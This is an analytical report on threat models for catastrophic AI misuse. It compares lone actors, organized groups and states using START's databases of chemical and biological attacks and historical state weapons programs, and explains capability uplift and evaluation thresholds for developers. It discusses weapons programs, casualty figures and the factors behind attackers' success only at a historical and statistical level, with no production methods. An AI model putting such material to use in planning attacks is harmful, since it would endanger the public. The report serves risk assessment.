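# Lone Actors and Organized Groups in Catastrophic Misuse: The Historical Record and AI Threat Models

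## Attackers, damage and what uplift means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can explain chemistry, help with laboratory work and write software. Most people who use them this way are students, scientists and engineers, but the same help is available to someone who wants to poison, infect or rob large numbers of people. Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm on a scale far beyond ordinary crime. The usual concerns are chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

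Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, and the testers have to choose whose success to measure. They might choose a student with no laboratory experience, a trained virologist, a criminal gang or a government program. The choice matters because a system may greatly help the student without helping the virologist. Testers who measure the wrong person's progress can approve a dangerous system, or restrict a useful one to stop an attacker who would have failed anyway. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research non-profit GovAI, cites a warning from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Whether novices are the people to worry about is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what attackers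 have done in the past.

### Types of attacker

A lone actor is one person who plans and acts without direction from an organization. A small cell is two to nine people who act together outside the control of any larger organization. Organized groups are non-state bodies with members, leaders and resources, including cults, terrorist and criminal organizations, and insurgent armies. State actors are governments, their forces and agencies, and groups that work under their direction.

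Researchers draw the line between lone actors and groups in different places. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes the databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks kept by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. START records individuals separately from "small autonomous cells", which typically have two to nine people who share an ideological motive. Righetti counts up to five people acting without direction as a "lone wolf", so three friends who plot an attack on their own initiative are a cell to START and a lone wolf to Righetti. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, grouped lone actors with autonomous cells and compared both with formal organizations. Pantucci (2011), in *A Typology of Lone Wolves*, sorted Islamist plotters in Europe and North America into loners, lone wolves, lone attackers and the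 "lone wolf pack", a term he admitted is a paradox. In START's data, individuals account for 14 percent of recorded events, and individuals and cells together account for 22 percent.

Most of these schemes classify attackers more by whether an organization directs them than by how many there are. Righetti's lone wolves include Omar Mateen, who shared the Islamic State's ideology but had no formal links with it and took no instructions from it. The few people who plotted a chemical attack in Sydney in 2017 count as part of an organized group because an Islamic State controller in Syria directed them.

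Much of the data excludes states by definition. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* defines terrorism as force or violence "by a nonstate actor" in pursuit of a political, economic, religious or social goal. A terrorism database therefore can't show whether governments have killed more people than other attackers. The CBRN databases also left out purely criminal poisonings until START built a separate prototype for them. Every classification depends on attribution, the finding of who carried out an attack, which can be more or less certain. START could not assign an actor type to about one event in seven.

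An attacker's type also doesn't determine how much it can spend. Righetti's wider list classifies threat actors by skill and money, from one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree and $10,000 to $1 million, up to a world-class team with more than $100 million. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. South Africa spent $30 million on its biological weapons program and Iraq spent $80 million, although the cult's figure covers other weapons as well. The Soviet Union spent about $35 billion, so Aum's spending was much closer to South Africa's and Iraq's than theirs was to the Soviet Union's.

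An insider is an attacker of any type who uses legitimate access to materials, facilities or systems. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, is one of Righetti's examples of a lone wolf, and he was also a scientist at a US Army laboratory that worked on anthrax. If the FBI was right, he acted alone with skills and equipment that a state had supplied. Binder reports that sophisticated pursuit or use of biological agents by non-state actors is extremely rare and occurs only in criminal cases with insiders. Organized groups have insiders too. The criminal organization that released a toxic fumigant in Hawaiian nightclubs between 2015 and 2017 had a termite fumigation company among its businesses. A developer learns little about insiders from tests on untrained outsiders, because insiders already have the access and much of the practice.

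The word "lone" can also mislead. CNA (2025), a non-profit research organization, reports that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged lone actors the most lethal domestic violent extremist threat in 2022, because they can radicalize independently and get weapons easily. They also leave fewer traces for police to find. But for CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (2025), researchers scored offenders on 20 variables measuring how closely each was affiliated with others. Few scored zero and most fell in the middle of the range, so the researchers concluded that lone versus group is a false dichotomy. Offenders with a history of mental health problems tended to score lower. The data cover only the United States and leave out Islamist attackers, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

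CNA's *The Role of Extremist Communities in Radicalization* (2026) describes lone actors who lack co-conspirators but may still get guidance and influence from extremist communities. Someone with such ties already has a source of advice, so an AI system adds only what those communities could not provide. For chemical and biological weapons that could still be a lot, since Binder finds that violent non-state actors generally lack significant skills in either field. The FBI's reasoning does not carry over to these weapons because it depends on easy access to weapons, and nobody gets a biological weapon easily.

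### Measures of damage

Researchers usually report deaths, injuries or direct financial loss. Deaths are the least ambiguous of these measures, but the data are incomplete. START found too little public information to give a death toll for 28 of the 284 attacks in its main event database, or an injury toll for 38. Even after a long trial over the Hawaiian nightclub attacks, there was no public figure for the number of people hurt. An hour of coughing and permanent lung damage each count as one injury. Direct financial loss is the money that victims lose or spend because of an attack, such as stolen funds, ransoms and repairs. It excludes the effects on customers who go without a service and patients whose treatment is delayed, so it can greatly understate the harm from a cyberattack on a hospital.

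Adding these measures together requires putting a dollar value on a death. Righetti does this by treating 12,000 additional expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million a death. Halving that value would move a large bank theft up the ranking relative to a disease outbreak, even if the deaths and losses from each stayed the same.

Expected deaths can also be mistaken for actual deaths. An analyst calculates them by multiplying the chance of an event by its toll, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an epidemic that kills two million people comes to 2,000 expected deaths a year. In almost every year, no one would die from such an epidemic. Listing the 2,000 beside the toll of past attacks can lead readers to take a forecast for a count of people who died.

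There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic". Righetti gives "over 100,000 deaths" as an example of a catastrophic outcome, defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, and uses a figure of $100 billion for OpenAI's category of "severe harm". All of these are far above anything in START's main event database, where attacks since 1990 have caused a total of 546 known deaths (Binder thinks the real number is probably higher). No recorded non-state CBRN attack has been catastrophic by these standards, so anyone who forecasts one that is catastrophic is extrapolating from much smaller events.

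### Threat models, uplift and evaluations

A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, by what route, and what now prevents it. Suppose a parent worries that a sixteen-year-old will take the family car out at night. In the parent's threat model, the teenager would use the key that hangs in the hall, but is prevented from taking the car by not knowing how to drive a manual.

Capability uplift is how much more likely an actor is to succeed with an AI system than with the other tools available. Suppose a teenager who hasn't learned to drive wants to get a car down the street. If the chance of success is 20 percent with online videos and friends who drive, and 35 percent with an AI tutor, the uplift is 15 percentage points. It would be 35 points only if the teenager had no chance without the tutor. An older sister with a license would succeed every time with or without the tutor,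 so her uplift is zero, even though she may well be the one who takes the car.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or can help a person do. The parent could quiz the tutor about clutch control. A better but more expensive evaluation would put forty beginners in an empty parking lot, give half of them the tutor and the rest only the videos, and count how many in each group can drive a lap. The tutor might answer every quiz question correctly and the beginners might still stall, because much of driving is tacit knowledge. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and from others, and it is hard to pass on in writing. Neither evaluation would measure whether the teenager wants to take the car, or whether someone would hear the engine.

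Righetti describes three barriers to an epidemic attack by a lone actor: knowing which pathogen would spread, obtaining materials and working for months undetected, and having the laboratory skill. Experts Righetti interviewed did not think any single barrier stops every attempt. They compared the barriers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together block most paths. Removing one barrier adds less risk when the others are strong, and removing two can add much more risk than the sum of removing each one alone.

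This affects where to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Righetti proposes a threshold with two parts. In a randomized trial, an AI system would have to enable an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts would also have to judge that the system helps produce satisfactory attack plans. Someone using a system that met only the laboratory part would still have to avoid detection.

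### Three questions and a formula

Arguments about which attackers matter often conflate who did the most damage in the past, whose chance of success AI raises the most, and whom a model's safeguards can stop. These can be different attackers. A beginner with no record of attacks may gain a great deal from a chatbot, while a government with the worst record may gain little because it already employs chemists. Safeguards may also fail to stop that government, since a company's refusals do not bind a state that runs its own model.

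Righetti chose to study lone wolves because they are among the least capable attackers today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. This reason concerns potential uplift, and a beginner who cannot turn advice into working laboratory technique may still gain little. Righetti leaves state programs and well-resourced groups to separate analysis, and suggests treating the lone-wolf estimate as a lower bound on total biological risk.

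A simple formula puts the pieces together for each type of attacker:

added risk = number of actors × share who try × rise in chance of success × damage if they succeed

The total is the sum of the results for all types. Righetti's model has six factors, which fit into these four because it splits the chance of success into the ability to make the virus, the chance of escaping detection and the chance that the release grows into an epidemic.

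The formula can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there are a million unskilled individuals, of whom one in a million tries each year. AI raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and a successful attack kills 100 people. The added risk is 1 × 0.01 × 100, or one expected death a year. Suppose there are also twenty organized groups, of which one in twenty tries each year. AI raises their chance of success from 20 to 25 percent, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The added risk is 1 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 expected deaths a year. Nearly all the added risk comes from the groups, even though AI makes the individuals eleven times as likely to succeed and the groups only a quarter more likely.

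If refusals cancel nine-tenths of the individuals' gain and none of the groups', they prevent 0.9 of those 51 expected deaths. A developer could reasonably design its tests around individuals, because its safeguards work on them, and still leave most of the danger in place. Individuals can become the larger risk if their weapon is contagious, because an infectious disease can spread without a large organization. If the weapon is a virus that kills a million people, the individuals' added risk rises to 10,000 expected deaths a year. This is much of the reason to worry about lone actors and pandemics in particular.

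The formula assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. But Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors and cells seem largely to match their CBRN ambitions to their abilities, so people who become more able may also become more willing to try. In that case, the middle two terms should be replaced by the share who try with AI times their chance of success, minus the share who try without AI times their chance of success. If attempts by the individuals in the first example doubled, their added risk would rise from 1 expected death a year to 2.1.

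Estimates of damage also need a baseline, because an attacker who gives up on one weapon may turn to another. Of 32 CBRN plots that START recorded as abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. The Sydney cell went from a chemical plan to a bomb on an aircraft, then back to a chemical plan. The formula should therefore use the damage from the AI-assisted attack minus the damage the same person would have done otherwise. That difference can be negative if AI assistance leads a competent bomber to attempt a poisoning that fails. Binder makes a similar point about governments, which might sometimes do better not to push plotters from a CBRN plan that is likely to fail toward a bomb.

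## Databases of chemical and biological attacks by individuals and groups

To apply the formula for added risk, an analyst needs to know how many attackers of each type have tried, how many succeeded and how many people they hurt. A handful of databases contain some of this information for chemical and biological weapons. People acting alone account for 14 percent of events in one of START's databases and 87 percent in another. The figures differ because the first database covers politically motivated plots around the world, while the second covers crimes, most of them in the United States.

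### How researchers built the databases

*Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) describes an early database compiled at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California. The team searched news reports and other unclassified sources for every case since 1900 in which criminals or terrorists had tried to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. By January 1999 they had 415 incidents, which they divided into terrorist events, criminal events and state-sponsored assassinations. Many of the biological cases were hoaxes. The FBI opened 181 investigations involving such materials in 1998, up from about a dozen a year before the late 1990s. About 80 percent of the incidents were hoaxes.

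Some well-known cases were doubtful too. The Monterey project commissioned detailed histories of seven groups and individuals linked to biological agents, and two of the stories appeared to be false. One, about an American revolutionary movement called the Weather Underground, came from a customs informant. The other was about the Red Army Faction in West Germany, and the German government later repudiated it.

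START's researchers judged the older collections inadequate for statistical analysis. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, most of them treated every source as equally reliable and made little effort to check that an event had happened. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced START's replacement, which then held 517 events from 1990 to 2017. For 98 of its main variables, the researchers rated how credible or uncertain the information was. START has since extended the database to June 2024 and searched again for older cases it had missed.

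An event qualifies if it was intentional, involved violence or a plan or threat of violence (including violence against property), showed at least signs of an ideological motive, and was the work of a person or group operating independently of any state. A group that gets weapons or training from a government still qualifies, as long as the government does not direct its operations. START also records plots that the police broke up or the plotters abandoned. If a plotter wanted one poison and ended up with another, the database lists the one the plotter wanted, so a list of agents from it partly reflects what plotters sought rather than what they obtained.

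START's staff work only from public material. They do not use classified files and do not interview investigators.

### Ideological plots and attacks since 1990

Binder's January 2025 summary lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Formal groups account for 64.4 percent of the 593 events, individuals for 14.2 percent and small cells for 7.8 percent. START could not determine the type of attacker for the other 13.7 percent. Individuals and small cells would account for about 36 percent of events even if they were responsible for all of the undetermined ones.

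These percentages are shares of events, so a foiled plot counts as much as a massacre. The organized groups' 64.4 percent does not measure their share of the damage, and Binder does not divide the deaths by type of attacker. The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people, or about 16 a year worldwide, and injured at least 5,845. START could confirm deaths in only 65 of the attacks. Binder's report gives this share as 31.3 percent, but 65 of 284 is 22.9 percent, or 25.4 percent if the 28 attacks with no reliable death toll are left out.

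Cults went from plot to attack in 27 of 44 events, Islamists in 70 of 199 and right-wing plotters in only 2 of 22. Binder's table labels these rates "success", but they include failed attempts.

The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of US strategy, used START's data to rank the organizations that used chemical agents most often between 1990 and 2020. The Islamic State had 31 uses, the East Turkistan Liberation Organization (a separatist group in China) 21, the Taliban 17, Aum Shinrikyo 16 and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge 15. These five groups account for 100 of the roughly 200 uses by terrorists of all kinds.

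Three of those five fought as insurgent armies during the period. Binder found that at least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43 percent, took place where an insurgency was under way, though this does not establish that insurgents carried out each one. Binder argues that researchers have for decades wrongly treated insurgents as just another kind of terrorist. Insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups. Over about 40 years, insurgents' chemical attacks have become more sophisticated, but they have shown very little interest in biological weapons. So in this record, the typical organized chemical attacker looks more like a small army than a cult or a terrorist cell.

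The number of events per year rose quickly in the early 1990s and has mostly fallen since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events was 2017. One group in China accounted for 22 events in 1998. The three other surges each came mainly from one organization: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The yearly total depends heavily on whether one such organization is active, so an average is a poor guide to any particular year. Since 2021, every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia.

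Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found a similar decline in the Global Terrorism Database, a much larger START collection that covers attacks with any weapon. They counted 353 chemical attacks. The annual number peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five in 2020 and 2021. Because the decline began in 2016, they doubt that the COVID-19 pandemic caused it. They suggest better policing and international pressure on terrorist groups as possible reasons, but did not test either.

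### Criminal poisonings

While working on other data, START's researchers kept finding purely criminal poisonings, many of which had caused or could have caused large numbers of casualties. The ideological database omits such cases, including four of the five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012.

START's prototype criminal database records 71 events, of which 48 were attacks or attempts. Individuals were responsible for 87.3 percent of the events. The criminal organization behind the Hawaiian nightclub attacks was responsible for five events, or 7 percent. The 71 events killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180.

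The criminal database records about 45 injuries per event, compared with about 10 in the ideological database. The gap is partly an artifact of how cases were selected. The criminal database mainly covers 2014 to 2023, but START added some "noteworthy" cases from 2005 to 2013, and people tend to remember cases that hurt many victims. Crimes might also do more harm than their motives suggest because, according to Binder, many of the attackers exposed the public to a chemical or toxin to punish an employer or a business rival, which hurts far more people than poisoning one chosen victim. Some of the large casualty counts came from the attackers' ignorance or indifference.

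START also has a database of 541 identified individuals who used or tried to use these weapons between 1932 and 2024, for ideological or criminal reasons. Of these, 184 acted alone, 97 belonged to small cells and 260 belonged to organized groups. Of those who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives, 27 had a known ideology and 21 had motives that START could not determine. Only six members of organized groups had criminal motives. Excluding people with criminal motives therefore removes most of the known lone actors but almost none of the members of organized groups.

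Twelve people in this database, all with criminal motives, acted alone and killed at least five victims each, for a total of 203 deaths. They killed 17 people on average, more than the 12 deaths Tucker gives for Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, although START selected them because they had killed so many. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and START judged that the others probably did not.

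At least eleven people seem to have killed many victims without advanced training, and most or all of them did it without AI. This counts against the idea that lack of expertise is what has held lone poisoners back. For these killers, access to victims and willingness to kill probably mattered more than technical knowledge. But the data do not show how many people with the same education tried and failed, so we can't use them to estimate how much training would have improved an attacker's chances. START knows the education level of only 148 of the 541 people in the database, and 54 of those 148 had some postgraduate education. These cases also don't show that expertise matters less for making a virus, which is much harder than poisoning someone.

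The totals of the three databases should not be added together, because the databases cover different years and someone in the database of people may also be linked to an event in one of the others.

| START database | What one entry is | Motives | Years | Entries | Lone actors | Small cells | Organized groups | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | A plot or attack | Ideological | 1990–2024 | 593 | 14.2% | 7.8% | 64.4% | 546 |
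| Criminal events | A plot or attack | Criminal | Mainly 2014–2023 | 71 | 87.3% | Not given | 7% (one organization) | 64 |
| Actors | An identified person | Both | 1932–2024 | 541 | 34% | 18% | 48% | No total given |

The National Academies report a fourth figure, that about 55 percent of perpetrators were lone actors when researchers counted terrorists and other attackers together. Someone could accurately quote one of these figures to argue that lone actors are the main problem, or another to argue that they are a minor one.

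### Lone actors compared with organizations

Ackerman and Pinson compared lone actors with organizations using START's event data and a companion database on people who sought radiological or nuclear materials. They found that lone actors had plotted less often, with cruder weapons and on a smaller scale. Lone actors cared less about shared religious or ethnic causes and more about narrow, personal ones. Their plots also got better media coverage than organizations' plots. This affects the data, because START relies on public sources and is more likely to record plots that interest reporters.

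START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, a summary of a talk by Pinson on this research, reports that lone actors and unaffiliated cells together accounted for 14 percent of 458 events from 1990 to 2011. (Binder's newer figure of 14.2 percent is for individuals only.) Pinson said that lone actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". But 51 percent of their events ended in an actual attack, compared with 42 percent for formal organizations, and only they had carried out radiological attacks.

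The difference between 51 and 42 percent is weak evidence that lone actors are better at carrying out their plans. Fourteen percent of 458 is about 64 lone-actor events, and 51 percent of those is about 33 attacks. At the organizations' rate there would have been about 27, and a difference of six could easily be chance. The 51 percent figure is also likely to be too high. An organization's abandoned plan may come to light years later through a captured document or a former member. If one person reads about poisons for a month and then loses interest, there is often no one to report it, so the failure never enters the data.

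The National Academies counted each perpetrator of a chemical plot once, however many plots they had, and got the opposite result. Of 78 formal organizations, 28 (36 percent) had used a chemical agent at least once, compared with 8 of 38 individuals (21 percent). This comparison favors organizations, because one that plots ten times has ten chances to carry out at least one attack. Some of the individuals had serious plots. START flags a chemical plot as of "heightened interest" if it involved at least five casualties, a warfare agent or a fairly sophisticated weapon, and 16 of the 38 individuals had such a plot, compared with 38 of the 78 organizations.

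In *Gauging the Threat*, Ackerman and Pinson (2013) predicted that the biggest threat could come from lone wolves as technology made dangerous agents easier to get. The next surge in attacks came instead from the Islamic State, a large organized group. The combined share of lone actors and cells did rise, from 14 percent in the data through 2011 to 22 percent in the data through 2024, but some of that increase may be due to START revising its coding rules and adding older cases between the two versions.

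### Biological attacks

Only 28 of the 284 ideological attacks involved biological weapons. START has recorded no biological attack or attempt since 2011 that used anything except a toxin, a poison that comes from a living organism and does not spread from person to person. All the biological events in the criminal database also involved toxins, mostly ricin. The calculations that make lone actors look so dangerous assume a contagious weapon, which nobody in either database has tried to use in more than a decade.

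Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the Global Terrorism Database for attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. They found 33, or 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks, which killed 9 people and injured 806. Twenty-one were in the United States. Anthrax was the most common agent, and they attribute most of the anthrax attacks to a single suspected perpetrator. In a dataset this small, a few people can account for most of the attacks.

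Two cases also account for most of the harm. Tucker counted 751 people who fell ill in 1984 after Rajneeshee cult members contaminated salad bars in Oregon. If the Global Terrorism Database uses a similar count, that attack caused more than nine-tenths of the 806 injuries. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five of the nine people who died. An organized group therefore caused most of the injuries and, if the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, a lone insider caused most of the deaths. Tin and colleagues conclude that bioterrorism can cause mass injuries "unmatched by conventional weapons". It might, but their data support this only weakly, since nearly all the injuries came from one outbreak of food poisoning that killed nobody.

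Tucker also compared the 66 criminal and 55 terrorist incidents involving biological agents in the Monterey database from 1960 to 1999. Eight of the criminal attacks caused casualties, killing 29 people and injuring 31. The Oregon attack was the only terrorist one that caused casualties. Tucker found few cases in which anyone had sought mass casualties with a biological agent, and none in which they succeeded. Tucker expected future incidents to be mostly hoaxes and small attacks such as food contamination, but also warned that the technical barriers to worse attacks were eroding. The forecast of mostly hoaxes and small attacks has held up well.

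*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 government-style risk assessment that listed 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015, with one death in total, and 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014. That is about one of each per year. Other estimates of how often these events have happened range from 0.35 to 3.5 per year, a tenfold difference.

These counts can't show how likely a particular kind of attacker is to try to get a biological weapon, because they leave out attackers who did not try. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, therefore combined START's data with cases of terrorism that did not involve such weapons, covering both individuals and groups from 1990 to 2016. McCann then used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each factor changed the odds that an attacker pursued a biological weapon when the other factors stayed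 the same.

The type of attacker and the attacker's ideology were the most important predictors of pursuit in McCann's analysis. Pursuit was less common in countries with greater ethnic divisions and in those with better scores on measures of governance, though the strength of the governance relationship varied. An analyst using the formula should therefore estimate the share who try separately for each type of attacker. But McCann counts someone who looked into a toxin and gave up the same as someone who killed people with it, so a strong predictor of pursuit may not predict harm.

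### What the databases miss

These databases omit attempts that never came to the attention of the police or the press. Binder thinks many people who carried out bombings and shootings may have first considered a chemical or biological attack and dropped the idea, though nobody has shown this. If so, the share who try is higher than the data suggest and the chance of success is lower.

Many perpetrators also remain unidentified, and these are more often the ones who carried out an attack. In the National Academies' data on chemical plots, 58 of the 76 incidents with an unknown perpetrator were actual uses of a chemical. This makes sense because police who break up a plot usually have the plotter in custody, while someone who releases a chemical may get away. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that organizations had claimed responsibility for only 14 percent of chemical attacks. START's database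 of people leaves out anyone unidentified, so it probably overrepresents attackers who were caught.

Countries with open courts are overrepresented. The United States accounts for 62 percent of the events in the criminal database and 35 percent of the people in the database of actors. Binder thinks the main reason is that American courts publish more than most others, and considers language barriers a minor factor. In many countries, a lone poisoner may go to prison without ever being publicly named. Nearly all the individuals in the data McCann used were also American, so a model could not include both a variable for North America and one for individuals. That makes it hard to tell whether a pattern reflects lone actors or American records.

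Governments can distort the count in the other direction. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, and only two others from 1990 to 2024. McCann notes that the East Turkistan Liberation Organization carried out almost two dozen chemical attacks in the late 1990s, which killed one person. The group ranks second in one database for its use of chemical weapons, but the Global Terrorism Database lists it for a single attack.

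START's event data also end in June 2024, before the AI systems that developers now test. START last updated the public version of the database, the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, on December 31, 2024. These figures can serve as a baseline for the period before such systems, but they can't show whether AI has had any effect on these attacks.

The biggest omission, attacks by states, is deliberate. Tucker included state-sponsored assassinations but not states' use of chemical or biological weapons in war.

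## Chemical and biological weapons used by states

Governments carried out the deadliest chemical and biological attacks on record. Armies have killed roughly a hundred thousand people with chemical weapons since 1915. Governments have used biological weapons in far fewer wars, although several spent decades preparing to use them. Estimates of deaths from biological weapons range from about 1,000 to more than half a million.

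### Chemical attacks from Ypres to Syria

On 22 April 1915, German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, and the other major armies of the First World War soon used gas too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2020), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, reports that the armies released about 124,200 tonnes of gas and killed more than 90,000 soldiers with it. *Chemical Weapons*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), puts the deaths at nearly 100,000. *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, gives 1.3 million casualties, including over 90,000 deaths. On these figures, about 7 percent of gas casualties died, and the armies used more than a tonne of gas for each death.

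No war since the First World War has involved nearly as much gas, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute. The heaviest use since then came in the war between Iraq and Iran. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* dates Iraq's first chemical attacks to August 1983, when its army was trying to stop mass infantry assaults. Iraq started with tear gas and mustard gas and moved on to nerve agents. On 16 March 1988 it attacked civilians in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Estimates of the death toll there usually range from about 3,200 to 5,000. Estimates of Iranian soldiers killed by chemical weapons vary more but also run into the thousands. Saddam Hussein credited chemical weapons with winning the war, and in 1991 he used sarin against a Shi'ite uprising.

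Rhodesia's white-minority government used poison on a smaller scale in the late 1970s, when its security forces got contaminated supplies to nationalist guerrillas. The surviving records are incomplete, and estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than a thousand. By some accounts, the technical staff was one scientist and perhaps a technician. If so, a team no bigger than a small cell may have killed as many people as all the non-state attackers in START's main database. But the team worked for a state, which protected it from the police and gave it a network of agents who could reach the victims.

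The worst chemical attack in Syria came on 21 August 2013, when rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, while people slept. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2025), a monitoring group, recorded 1,144 deaths there, about 76 percent of everyone killed in the government's chemical attacks, which implies a total of about 1,500. Other counts for Ghouta range from the 281 deaths that French intelligence could confirm to the US government's 1,429. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes a UN commission's finding that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. New Lines Magazine's *The Continuing Tragedy of Ghouta's Chemical Attacks* reports that the monitoring group counted 222 chemical attacks in Syria up to August 2023 and attributed about 98 percent to government forces and 2 percent to the Islamic State. UN and OPCW investigators also found that government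 forces were the main users.

In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed a cache of chemical weapons that Syria's fallen government had never declared. Syrian authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In October, the state news agency's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reported that the new government had given its predecessor's files to the OPCW. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) discusses the danger that other leftover weapons could fall into the wrong hands. A group that captured finished weapons would have little need for an AI system's help with chemistry.

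### Comparing armies with terrorists

START counted 546 known deaths from non-state attacks between 1990 and 2024. Over about a decade within that period, the Syrian government's chemical attacks killed nearly three times as many people. Even using the French figure for Ghouta, the Syrian total would exceed 600. Gas deaths in the First World War were more than 160 times START's total.

Much of the difference between states and non-state groups comes from quantity. EUISS estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union together held 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes of chemical agents, possibly more, in the last decade of the Cold War. Iraq's arsenal was in the low thousands of tonnes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, mostly ingredients, and Libya made some 24 tonnes of mustard agent. Aum Shinrikyo wanted 80 tonnes of sarin but made only kilograms.

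An army at war has factories, aircraft and artillery, and it does not have to hide from the police, so the deaths at Ypres are poor evidence about what a cult or a lone poisoner could do. Halabja and Ghouta were closer to terrorism because the victims were mostly civilians in their own towns, but the attackers still used military weapons from a state's stockpile. The comparison between states and terrorists is therefore good evidence about who has done the most damage, but not about who would gain most from an AI system.

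### Japan's biological attacks in China

Japan ran the most extensive campaign of biological warfare on record. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, concludes that almost all the known victims of such warfare were Chinese people, mostly civilians, killed in this campaign. Estimates of their number vary widely. Martin, Christopher and Eitzen, in *History of Biological Weapons*, a chapter in a US Army medical textbook, estimate 580,000 deaths, while a summary from A.T. Still University gives a range of 1,000 to over 222,000 casualties. It is hard to tell which epidemics Japan caused because Japanese officials destroyed research sites and documents after the surrender, and war and famine were killing millions of Chinese people in the same years.

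The best-documented attack killed far fewer people. In October 1940, Japanese bombers spread plague in the city of Ningbo, and researchers later identified 106 people who died, by name (Tsuneishi 2005, *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*). It was the most lethal of a series of attacks on Chinese cities, but Tsuneishi considers it a military failure because heavy bombers had flown a risky low-altitude run to achieve it. The following year, precautions in the city of Changde kept casualties in single digits. If the high estimates are right, most of the deaths came from epidemics whose victims nobody traced by name.

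In 1942 the Japanese army used cholera on a large scale in Zhejiang province, and its own troops then moved into the contaminated area. More than 10,000 became casualties and more than 1,700 died, according to a captured Japanese medic who thought the real number of deaths was considerably higher. Martin and colleagues place what may be the same disaster at Changde in 1941. Tsuneishi writes that after the Zhejiang failure the army's general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons.

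Japan's biological weapons program failed despite its large staff. The network led by the army doctor Ishii Shiro had 10,045 staff by the end of 1939, including university researchers, and it killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Ishii told a superior in 1941 that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think".

### What biological programs cost and achieved

Later programs spent more and used their weapons less. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues from interviews with former weapons scientists that such programs are slow and expensive and rarely produce what their budgets would suggest. The costs below are not adjusted for inflation, so comparisons are rough.

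| Program | Length | Reported cost | What it produced | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several diseases in bombs and other munitions | None confirmed |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, no missiles | None |
| Iraq | About 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, probably ineffective | None |
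| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination | Small covert operations |

The Soviet biological weapons program employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities, compared with about 500 in Iraq's. Scholars disagree about how far the Soviet program got. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that its work on engineered pathogens never went beyond exploration. Smithson reports that the program made antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax into weapons, and that the economic collapse of 1991 stopped the more novel work before production. Much of the evidence comes from a senior defector, Ken Alibek. The CIA and the US Defense Department thought he exaggerated the quantities, although Western visitors later found very large production plants. No army ever tested these weapons in battle, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

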